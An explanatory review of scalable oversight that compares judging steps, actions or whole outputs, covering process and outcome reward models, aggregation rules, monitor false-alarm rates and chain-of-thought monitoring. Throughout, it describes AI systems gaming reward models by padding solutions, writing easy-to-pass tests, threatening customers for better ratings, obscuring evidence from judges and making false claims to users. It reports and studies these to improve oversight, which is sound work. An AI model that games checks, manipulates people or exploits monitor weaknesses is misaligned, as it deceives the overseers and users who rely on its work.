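# Choosing the unit of judgment in scalable oversight: steps, claims, actions or whole outputs

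## What a unit of judgment is, and how to measure one

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not have produced and cannot fully check. The usual definition, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), is the supervision of AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of what a task requires. An earlier definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), stresses that people have limited time for checking and that training has to make the most of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the two definitions together. Either problem can occur without the other, since a reviewer may have time to check a proof but be unable to follow it, or may follow it easily but have ten thousand more to check.

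The unit of judgment is the amount of work that an overseer, either a person or another model, judges with one verdict. Every oversight method sets this unit, but designers often choose it without much thought. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, looked at monitors that vet an agent's planned actions and found that designers had taken the unit as given or sized it to save computation.

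*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a refund desk for testing overseers. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent, a language model that can call software tools, has to establish who the customer is, find the order, consult the policy that covers the item and check that the order is eligible. It then refunds the exact amount or escalates the case, and writes a reply. As at a real refund desk, the payment tool will pay out whether or not anyone has confirmed eligibility. An overseer could judge a single tool call, such as the refund, before the money is sent. It could also judge a batch of calls, the plan before the agent has carried out any of it, the reasoning the agent wrote along the way (its trace), or the reply to the customer. Or it could judge the whole run from the full record of thoughts, actions and results, which researchers call a trajectory.

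A fault can lie in a sequence of actions or in a single claim. Suppose the agent refunds the right amount but skips the eligibility check. The refund call and the reply each look fine on their own, and only the sequence is wrong. Suppose instead that the agent follows the procedure but falsely tells the customer that it has also cancelled a subscription. Every call before the reply is sound, so an overseer who approves payments has nothing to object to.

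### Unit, view and aggregation rule

Arguments about the unit are often really about the view, which is everything the overseer may read while giving a verdict. The view can be larger or smaller than the unit. For example, an overseer who judges only a refund call may still read the whole conversation that preceded it, while one who judges the whole run may see only the request and the reply.

Mohammadi kept the unit fixed at one verdict per run and varied what the judge saw. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was word for word the same as in a sound run. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply could not separate these from sound runs, and no model could have, because the inputs were identical. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 sound runs. When it was shown every step but asked only about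 the reply, it flagged 138 of the 200, so the instruction mattered too. A result that seems to favour judging steps over judging outcomes may therefore be due mostly to what the judge saw or how it was prompted, rather than to the unit.

Changing the unit can also change what the overseer sees by accident. If an overseer approves eight calls before the agent makes any of them, the overseer judges the eighth without the results of the first seven, which call-by-call approval would have supplied. Han and colleagues traced much of the weakness of long batches to these missing results.

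An aggregation rule, such as "reject the run if the overseer flags any call", turns verdicts on units into a verdict on the whole. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, separates scoring from aggregation in the same way for process reward models. The model scores each step of a mathematical solution, a rule combines the scores, and a selector picks the solution with the best combined score. A different rule can change which solution the selector picks, even when the step scores are the same.

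### The schemes, and three tests for them

Quite different oversight schemes involve a choice of unit. Process supervision gives training feedback on each intermediate step, while outcome supervision gives it only on the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two in mathematics. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a model called the monitor reads another model's trace and flags what looks wrong. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the case that matters most is a trace that reaches the correct answer through a faulty step, because the answer then gives the monitor no hint of the error.

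A critic is a model that points out alleged flaws in an answer, so the overseer can check those instead of searching for flaws unaided. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the overseer, here called the judge, picks a side. The judge may rule on the whole exchange or on one sub-claim, a smaller claim that the debaters say the larger one depends on. Task decomposition splits a task or an answer into parts small enough for the overseer to judge, then combines the results. In approval schemes, the overseer, which may be a person or a model, must approve a unit of an agent's work, such as one refund or a whole plan, before any of it takes effect.

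It is too early to rank these units for agents at work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that step-level supervision has done well in mathematics, where a step can have an answer that someone can verify locally, but that open-ended agent work often provides no such answers to use as labels. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, although developers apply related control techniques to agents in operation.

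Two of the three tests for a unit of judgment are accuracy, which is how well the verdicts separate faulty work from sound work, and manipulability, which is how easily the judged system can win a verdict it does not deserve. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) in which a single adviser argued for an answer while a human judge asked questions. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. A refund agent could similarly obscure an improper payment by splitting it into two that each look small. The danger grows as the judged system's ability exceeds the overseer's by more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. They estimated that an overseer 400 points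 weaker in general ability would succeed in 51.7% of debates, but in only 9.4% to 13.5% of plays of three other games, one of which was finding a hidden backdoor in code.

An overseer's effort can be measured in tokens for a model and attention for a person. Larger units take less effort per action because each call to an overseer has a fixed overhead. Han and colleagues measured about 655 tokens per call plus 135 for each action reviewed, so checking actions one at a time uses about 790 tokens per action, while checking them in groups of eight uses about 217. The measure should also include the effort of clearing false alarms.

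### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and informedness

Accuracy takes two numbers. The catch rate *c* is the share of faulty work that the overseer flags; papers also call it recall or sensitivity. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of sound work that the overseer flags, which some papers call false rejection. The difference is informedness, which statisticians also know as Youden's index:

J = *c* − *f*

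J is 1 when the overseer separates faulty from sound work perfectly, and 0 when it flags both at the same rate, which makes its verdicts uninformative.

An overseer that rejects every refund run catches every bad refund, so *c* = 1, but it also rejects every good one, so *f* = 1 and J = 0. An 8-billion-parameter model in Mohammadi's tests nearly did this, flagging 397 of 400 runs. Its catch rate was 99% and its F1 score was 0.852. F1 is a common summary that combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged work that is really faulty. But the model had flagged all 100 sound runs, so its J was −0.01. The F1 score looked good only because three quarters of the runs in the test were faulty. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, warns more generally that a system with worse informedness can appear better when measured by recall, precision or F-measure.

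Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound work that the overseer passes. It holds the same information as J:

(*c* + (1 − *f*)) / 2 = (1 + *c* − *f*) / 2 = (1 + J) / 2

A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is therefore chance, and 0.8 means a J of 0.6. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for choosing which models to use as judges, because plain accuracy, precision and F1 all shift with the proportion of faulty work in the test.

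J weighs the two error rates equally, which a deployer may not want. Han and colleagues give a more general score, *c* − *w* × *f*, where *w* is the odds that a piece of work is sound, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If 5% of refund runs are faulty, the odds are 19 to 1, so J is the right score for a team that would accept up to 19 false alarms to avoid one bad refund. A team that would accept only five should use *w* = 3.8.

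### From single steps to whole runs

Suppose the overseer judges each tool call and rejects the run if it flags any of them. Suppose too that its errors on different calls are independent. A sound run of *n* steps passes only if every step passes, which has probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the false-alarm rate for the run is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the overseer rejects 6% of sound six-step runs, 40% of sound 50-step runs and 63% of sound 100-step runs.

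The catch rate rises as well, for a reason that does the overseer little credit. Take a run with exactly one faulty step. The overseer misses it only by passing the faulty step and all *n* − 1 sound ones, so the catch rate for the run is 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtract the run's false-alarm rate and most of the terms cancel:

J for the run = (*c* − *f*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ = J for the step × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹

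An overseer that catches 70% of faulty steps and flags 1% of sound ones has a J of 0.69 per step. Over runs of 50 steps, it catches 82% of faulty runs and rejects 40% of sound ones, so its J falls to 0.42. The extra 12 percentage points in the catch rate come from runs where the overseer missed the fault but happened to flag a sound step.

One remedy is a stricter threshold for each step. But keeping the false-alarm rate of 50-step runs at 5% requires a rate of about 0.1% per step, and an overseer that cautious will miss more errors. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) set the threshold on whole runs instead. They define the false-alarm rate as the chance that a sound run's score crosses the threshold at any step. They collect sound runs, record the most suspicious score in each, and place the threshold above all but a chosen fraction of these scores, with a margin for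 sampling error. This works for runs of any length and any pattern of dependence between steps, provided that later runs resemble the collected ones. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%, the method needs at least 59 sound runs. With fewer, it returns a threshold that no run can cross, so it never raises an alarm.

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged runs when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of 50-step runs are faulty and the overseer catches 95% of those. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 are faulty and the overseer flags 47 or 48 of them. It also flags 40% of the 950 sound runs, about 375, so only about 11% of the flagged runs are faulty. Monitors in current use do somewhat better on test collections. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent safety monitors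 fell on safe runs. That share would be higher in traffic with fewer unsafe runs.

The problem is easy to miss in small tests. Mohammadi's better overseer raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of the desk's runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags could be correct.

### When errors go together

These figures assume that false alarms on different steps are independent, which is rarely true. An unusual order, for example, may look suspicious at every call that touches it. Suppose the false-alarm rate averages 1% per step. If the overseer flags every step of one sound run in a hundred and nothing in the others, it rejects 1% of sound 50-step runs. If it never flags more than one step in a sound run, it rejects 50% of them. With 5% of runs faulty and 95% of those caught, 83% of flagged runs are faulty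 in the first case and 9% in the second. The per-step false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate for whole runs, which has to be measured directly.

Correlation also weakens the obvious remedy of asking several overseers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items on which 100 people had already voted. The calculation starts from the average correlation φ between the errors of two judges, and the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

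*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Kohli measured φ at 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. As the number of judges *k* grows, the formula levels off at 1/φ, so no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel, or better, on every dataset. The size of the reduction varies between studies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

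Asking one model several times can be even less worthwhile. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from the same model, which raised the time per run from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds and brought no measurable gain. For invented promises in replies, the majority verdict missed 42 faults, and the model had not flagged 32 of those in any of its three verdicts.

### Choosing an aggregation rule

The "any flag rejects" rule suits an overseer that answers yes or no. When the overseer gives each step a score, such as its probability of being correct, there are more ways to combine the scores. We can compare two runs at the refund desk. In the first, the agent makes six calls. Five score 0.99, and the refund, which the agent issued without checking eligibility, scores 0.30. In the second, the agent makes fifty calls, and all of them score 0.98.

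| Rule | Six calls, one at 0.30 | Fifty calls, all at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Majority of steps above 0.5 | accept | accept |

The mean and the majority let five harmless look-ups outweigh an improper refund. The product scores the long, careful run nearly as low as the faulty one. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If they are calibrated probabilities and the errors are independent, 0.36 is the chance that all fifty calls are sound, and the low score is correct. If the overseer gives 0.98 to anything unremarkable, the product measures only the run's length. The minimum avoids this problem in the table, but only partly in practice. Rejecting a run when its lowest score falls below a cut-off is the same as rejecting it when any call is flagged, and the lowest of fifty noisy scores tends to be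 lower than the lowest of six.

In mathematics, the choice between taking the product of the step scores and taking the minimum has often made little difference to the answers. Lightman and colleagues used each rule to pick the best of 1,860 solutions per problem, and 78.2% of the picks were correct with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. When they counted steps of ambiguous quality as bad instead of good, the figures were 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum. They noted that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions.

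Zheng studied that length effect by deleting one step from a candidate solution, rescoring it and checking whether a different candidate now won. The winner changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, which is the product's *n*th root and so corrects for length. The difference appeared in all 14 combinations of scorer and problem set and averaged 9.6 percentage points. It is less clear that this instability reduces accuracy. With a scorer from the Qwen family, the two rules picked different solutions for 121 of 500 grade-school problems, but each got 447 right.

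The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) accepts the product or the minimum when each score is the probability that a particular step is correct. Some scorers instead learn to estimate the probability of reaching the right answer from the current step onward. These successive estimates depend on one another, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. The last estimate already takes the whole solution into account, and using it alone worked significantly better for several such scorers.

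The mean of the step scores has a mixed record. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) faults it for treating every step as equally important, and reports that weighting the final steps more heavily brought gains of 1.1 to 4.6 points on four sets of questions about tables. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean slightly outperformed the minimum, but the developers kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *AdaRubric* (2026) recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying. That seems right for the refund desk, where no number of correct look-ups makes up for an improper payment. A majority vote is reasonable when several overseers judge the same unit, subject to Kohli's discount, but it is hard to defend across the steps of one run.

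### Why a comparison of units needs matched sound work

A test that compares unit sizes needs sound work at every size. Suppose the manager of the desk wants to know whether the overseer should review calls singly or in batches of eight. The overseer catches 75% of faulty single calls and 95% of faulty batches, but it also rejects 10% of sound single calls and 60% of sound batches, so J is 0.65 for single calls and 0.35 for batches. Testing on faulty work alone can't reveal the false alarms, and the false-alarm rate on single calls may not hold for batches, since it can change with length.

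The sound work must also resemble the faulty work. Han and colleagues point out that in ordinary records, longer stretches of activity come with harder tasks and different errors in different places, so any of these could explain a change in the catch rate. Mohammadi's overseer that read only replies shows how much a poor match can mislead. It flagged 13 of 17 sound full-price refunds but none of 50 sound escalations, excluding those for orders already refunded. Its catch rate on faults it could not have seen ranged from 34% to 76%, depending on the kind of request in which each type of fault occurred. Subtracting its false-alarm rate on the general pool of sound runs (33.0%) from its overall catch rate (61.3%) gives 0.28. The figure fell to 0.16 when Mohammadi instead compared the faulty runs with the runs they were made from.

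Pairs of this kind are the cleanest design. The tester takes a sound piece of work, puts one fault into a copy, and has the overseer judge the two separately at each unit size. The fault and its surroundings stay the same while the unit changes. Han and colleagues did this with windows of one to eight planned actions, and found that the main effect of longer windows was more rejection.

Comparing verdicts on units of different sizes also requires a common scale. *BioPRM* (2026), a system for checking laboratory protocols in biology, catches 70.27% of faulty steps with a false-alarm rate of 1.61%. A separate output judges the whole protocol and catches 79.60% of faulty protocols with a false-alarm rate of 9.37%. J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, is about 0.69 for steps and 0.70 for protocols, but these values are not directly comparable, because someone deciding whether to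 run a protocol needs a verdict on all of it. If a protocol is rejected whenever any step is flagged, and errors are independent, the step verdicts would have a false-alarm rate above 9.37% for protocols of seven or more steps.

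## Grading reasoning in training: the final answer or each step

Researchers first compared units of judgment directly when they trained language models to solve mathematics problems. The overseer there is usually a reward model, a second language model that scores solutions. Developers train an outcome reward model on judgments of final answers and a process reward model on judgments of steps. They can use the scores to pick the best of many solutions or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the solver makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

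### How the two kinds of reward model work

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which grading the final answer and grading each step lead to different verdicts. A boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows, and the problem is to find how much water is in the boat when she reaches the shore. The solver correctly worked out that the shore was 80 feet away, but in its sixth step it wrote that the boat took on 0.2 litres for every ten feet, when the right rate was 0.2 litres per foot. It arrived at 1.6 litres and then gave 16 as its final answer, which happens to be correct.

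To train an outcome reward model, a developer samples many solutions and compares each final answer with an answer key. Uesato and colleagues labeled every step with the result, so every step of the boat solution would count as correct. The reward model learns to predict, after each step, whether the solution will reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues used the prediction at the end as the score for the whole solution.

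To train a process reward model, Uesato and colleagues showed people the problem, a reference solution and the solver's attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake count as correct and everything from it onwards as incorrect, so the boat solution gets five correct steps. Each label covers all the work up to that step, so the model's last prediction is a judgment of the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to judge each step separately, so they needed a rule for combining the step scores, such as multiplying them.

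### The early experiments

Uesato and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter solver on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision because the solver learns every step. Another learned only from answer checks. It generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on the ones with the right answer. At test time, each version produced 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

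| How the solver learned | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

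The two solvers got about the same number of answers right, but the one that learned from answer checks more often reached them through bad reasoning. Replacing the outcome reward model with a process reward model made much less difference. This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer. When they trained the solver with an outcome reward model instead of the answer check alone, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

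The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. Two people rated each solution. Both found an error 7.9% of the time, at least one did 31.7% of the time, and 19.8% is the average of those two figures. In the training data, which came from problems the solver tended to get wrong, raters agreed closely about where the first mistake was. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.915. Kappa was only 0.34 for whether a solution with the right answer contained a flaw. Human step labels therefore seem least reliable for solutions that reach the right answer, where checking the answer can't reveal flawed reasoning.

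Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model and harder problems, from the MATH collection of competition questions. With the product rule, their process reward model's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The process reward model was also the most accurate on recent science and mathematics exams, where it scored 72.9% with 100 solutions per question, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

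This comparison was uneven because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The process model learned mostly from convincing wrong solutions labelled by people, while the outcome model had about ten times as much training data, sampled at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with one of three kinds of label: the large model's labels for each step, its label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Training on step labels worked best at every amount of data, and training on the large model's whole-solution labels worked better than training on answer checks.

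Lightman and colleagues were unsure which of the last two was the fair baseline. Answer checks are the more literal form of outcome supervision, but they also accept answers that are right by luck, and MATH arguably exaggerates that weakness. Lightman's team preferred the stand-in's whole-solution verdicts but invited readers to draw their own conclusions. Those verdicts do seem the better baseline for choosing a unit of judgment, because moving from them to the stand-in's step verdicts changes only the unit. Moving from answer checks to step verdicts also changes the quality of the labels.

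The two studies are more consistent than they seem. Lightman and colleagues found that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and that process supervision outperforms outcome supervision as the number of labels grows. Uesato and colleagues worked with few process labels, training their process reward model on 1,560 labelled solutions. They also initialized it with the parameters of their outcome reward model, which they had trained on 96 solutions for each of about 7,000 problems.

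### What the labels cost

Uesato and colleagues obtained 9,856 step labels for their 1,560 solutions, or about six per solution. Raters marked only the first mistake, so each solution required one judgment, though a demanding one. Only 21 of 91 applicants passed the qualifying test, and the team then discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly because some raters disagreed too often with others. Lightman and colleagues released a much larger dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 11 per solution.

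Outcome supervision takes much less human work when there is an answer key. Uesato and colleagues estimate that a final answer takes one to four tokens of human-written text per question, while a full worked solution takes hundreds. Without a key, most of this advantage disappears. Lightman and colleagues point out that a person who has to decide whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway, so reporting where it is adds little work. They also found that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random.

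### When outcome feedback is enough in theory

The experiments don't settle whether outcome feedback contains too little information or training methods use it poorly. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that under certain conditions outcome feedback contains nearly all the information needed. They consider a run of *H* steps in which each step earns a reward but the learner sees only the total. From a set of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then treats that function's rewards as if they were labels for each step.

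The error in the estimated value of a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, is at most a constant times

√(*H*³ × *C* × log(*M*/δ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *M* is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the new policy. For each action in each state, divide how often the new policy takes it by how often the policy that produced the data took it, and *C* is the largest of these ratios. If *C* stays fixed, runs twice as long need at most about eight times as much data for the same guarantee. Step labels can still save data, but the saving grows only as a power of the run's length, not exponentially.

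This is surprising because errors on different steps could cancel and leave the total correct. The proof relies on different runs passing through the same state. If the estimates for the first half of a run were wrong by varying amounts, some combinations of beginnings and endings would give totals that do not match the observed ones. The result requires the true reward function to be among the candidates and the next state to depend only on the current state and action.

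Written reasoning fits this picture badly. If the state is all the text so far, then once two solutions differ by a word, they never share a state again. *C* then depends on the probabilities of whole solutions and can become enormous. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each step of a 50-step solution, the ratio for that solution is 2⁵⁰, about a thousand trillion. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they analyse a method that trains language models on preferences token by token.

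Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, derives a lower bound for long chains of reasoning. Suppose that a step could have gone well or badly, and let Δ² measure how different the solution's state is in the two cases. Each later step preserves at most a share η of that difference, because good and bad beginnings often lead to similar continuations. To tell the two cases apart from final outcomes *d* steps later, with a total error rate of at most ε, a learner needs at least

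*n* = (1 − ε)² / (ηᵈ × Δ²)

outcomes. With η at 0.9, Δ² at 0.1 and ε at 0.1, that is about 23 outcomes for a step ten steps from the end and about 305,000 for a step 100 steps from the end. The critical horizon is the distance at which the learner runs out of data. With a million outcomes it is about 110 steps, but it falls to about 32 if η is 0.7. Sampling more solutions from the same starting point helps only up to a limit, because their outcomes are correlated. The limit on the effective number is one over the correlation, as in Kohli's formula for panels of judges.

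Emadi defines *k*-step supervision, which labels every *k*th step as well as the outcome. With *k* = 1 this is nearly process supervision, and with *k* as large as the number of steps it is outcome supervision. Each label restarts the decay in signal, so labeling every ten steps would leave no step more than ten steps from a label. Emadi proves that even spacing is best for the hardest step when all steps lose signal at the same rate. But this works only if each label reflects whether the work so far is sound, as Uesato's labels did, because a label confirming that step 20 follows from step 19 gives no information about an error at step 14.

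The two theories are compatible. Emadi states that this kind of reasoning does not meet Jia and colleagues' conditions, because *C* grows exponentially with length. Their goals also differ, since Jia and colleagues want a policy that earns a high total reward, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good. In the 100-step example above, the bound implies that the early step changes the chance of final success by less than 0.1 percentage points. If that is because later steps would repair the mistake, a developer can ignore it when only the answer matters, but not when the reasoning must be sound. The effect can also be small because the solution would probably fail later anyway. In that case, outcome feedback gives the solver little help in fixing the early step until it has fixed the others.

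### How solvers game each kind of reward

A wrong answer is hard to get past an answer check, but the check rewards the boat solution as fully as a sound one. It also provides little information on hard problems. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the solver makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and no attempt is favoured. A solver that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all of eight independent attempts 66% of the time.

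Step scores can fill that gap, but they give the solver new ways to earn reward without solving the problem. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to any plausible step and training adds up the scores. A sound five-step solution earns 4.5, while a solution with nine harmless steps and one fatal error scored at 0.1 earns 8.2. Emadi warns that summed rewards favour chains that are mostly correct but invalid.

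One fix is to credit each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, instead of the sum. Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Stop Summation*, after finding that training on summed step scores collapsed early. With the minimum, the five-step solution gets 0.9 and the padded one gets 0.1. But the minimum tends to fall as solutions get longer, so the solver may get a higher reward by writing fewer and vaguer steps.

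Jia and colleagues analyse a different fix, which rewards each step by how much it changes the chance of success. A filler step that leaves the chance at 60% gets a reward of zero. In written reasoning, the rewards add up to the final result minus the starting chance, however many steps there are. They prove that this reward, known as the advantage, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also prove that training can settle on a worse policy if the reward is instead the chance of success itself, which gives the filler step 0.6.

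Changing how step scores are combined does not correct a reward model that misjudges steps. DeepSeek decided against step rewards for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, partly because a solver will learn to exploit a learned step score, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labeling could not scale.

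Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) demonstrate the exploitation in *VeriGate*. They trained solvers on the product of the step scores, which padding cannot raise. On a set of hard problems, the process reward model's average score for a solver's solutions still climbed to 0.51, although only 1.7% of the answers were right. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave the same solutions 0.03. The solver had learned to write long, neatly numbered solutions that the first reward model scored highly. Across six mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver averaged 10.0% after this training, compared with 24.8% after training on answer checks. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, the gap was only about one point.

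Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses answer checks whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, so a solver can never earn reward from step scores by giving up a right answer. VeriGate raised the smaller solver's average score from 24.8% to 27.8% and the larger one's from 42.0% to 43.6%. The gains of about 20% and 12% that Agrawal and colleagues report are averages of relative improvements. On one test, the larger solver's 50% improvement amounts to one more correct answer out of 30.

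Much of the gain seems to come from restricting when the step scores apply. With the same restriction but a single combined score for each solution, the smaller solver averaged 26.7%. A variant of GRPO that used only answer checks reached 26.6%. VeriGate also credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, which may bring back some of the incentive to pad solutions. If every step scores 0.9, the first step gets a credit of 3.6 in a four-step solution and 7.2 in an eight-step one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the credits for a problem has no effect on training, but padding one solution doesn't shift or rescale them all in the same way.

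### Learning to check steps from outcome labels

The outcome reward model in Uesato's experiment learned to check steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) turns that side effect into a method called TIPS. A model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. Training rewards the model only when that verdict is right. If careful step checking leads to better verdicts, the reward strengthens step checking too.

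They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Unlike the usual F1 score, the benchmark's F1 combines the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the right step with the share of sound solutions it reports as error-free, so a model that flags every solution as faulty scores zero. After training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human step labels scored 56.5, though it was also older and gave scores without writing out its reasoning. The improvement from training depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a related model give its labels without it, training improved its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

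The training improved step checking but barely improved the choice of answers. When the trained model picked the best of eight solutions, 73.3% of its picks were correct, compared with 72.8% before training. TIPS would therefore help a developer a lot in finding where the reasoning went wrong, but only a little in getting right answers.

The method depends on a close link between sound steps and good outcomes. Fan and colleagues prove that if the model cannot guess the outcome without its written thoughts, and the step labels largely determine the outcome, then accurate verdicts require those thoughts to carry information about the steps. The second condition often fails for agents, because a run can go wrong when the agent leaves out a needed action. On a benchmark of agent runs, training raised accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. Even in mathematics, one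 model's step labels peaked early and then got worse while its final verdicts kept improving, so tracking only verdict accuracy would have missed the decline.

### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Step rewards can also remove an incentive that outcome rewards create. Suppose the refund desk trains its agent on the ratings customers leave at the end of a conversation. If the agent hints early on that a low rating will delay the refund, ratings rise and training reinforces the hint. If each message's only reward is instead a rating an overseer gives when the agent sends it, the agent gains nothing from the higher customer rating, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hint as a threat. Uesato and colleagues made this argument in general terms, and added that the alternative, penalising manipulation, works only when people can detect it.

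Farquhar and colleagues (2025) built a training method on the same idea and called it MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It optimises each of the agent's steps separately, so no step earns credit for what happens later. The overseer supplies the foresight by rewarding steps that look likely to be useful. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded passing the tests, taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the reward for the tests did not depend on the program that came afterwards, so training did not push the model to make them easy. VeriGate's summed credit, by contrast, rewards early steps for the scores of later ones.

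The drawback is that the agent can learn only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layout. A developer can train on measured power use and area without understanding why a layout works, but judging each design decision takes an expert. If an unusual early decision would improve the layout in a way the expert does not expect, the agent never learns to make it.

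Training a solver one step at a time appears to sacrifice little accuracy in grade-school mathematics. Uesato and colleagues trained a solver this way by having it generate 96 candidates for the next step, keep the one with the best process score and continue from it. When a reward model chose among finished solutions, this solver got 12.9% of answers wrong, compared with 12.7% for a solver trained on scores for whole solutions. When each solver gave just one answer, the stepwise solver got 34.4% wrong and the other got 31.2% wrong. The two solvers also learned from different reward models, so stepwise training may not be the only reason for the gap. Short arithmetic problems are also an easy case, because a person can usually tell whether a step will help. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

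## Monitoring a model's written reasoning: one step at a time or the whole trace

The choice between judging steps and judging whole solutions comes up again after training, when someone has to decide whether to trust a model in use. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the model's trace and may return a yes or no, a probability that something is wrong, the number of the first faulty step, or a short reason that a person can check.

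Some monitors look for mistakes and others for misconduct, such as reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. Misconduct can take less context to detect. If the refund agent writes "this order is probably too old, but the payment tool will accept it", the monitor can flag that sentence almost on its own. To find a false step in a derivation, the monitor has to follow the earlier steps.

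| What the monitor judges | What it reads | When it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Each step as it appears | The task and the trace so far | Before the next step |
| A segment of several steps | The segment and a running summary of earlier ones | At the end of each segment |
| The whole trace | The task, the reasoning and the conclusion | When the reasoning is complete |
| The whole trace, with a trusted answer | The same, plus an answer known to be correct | Only when someone already has the answer |
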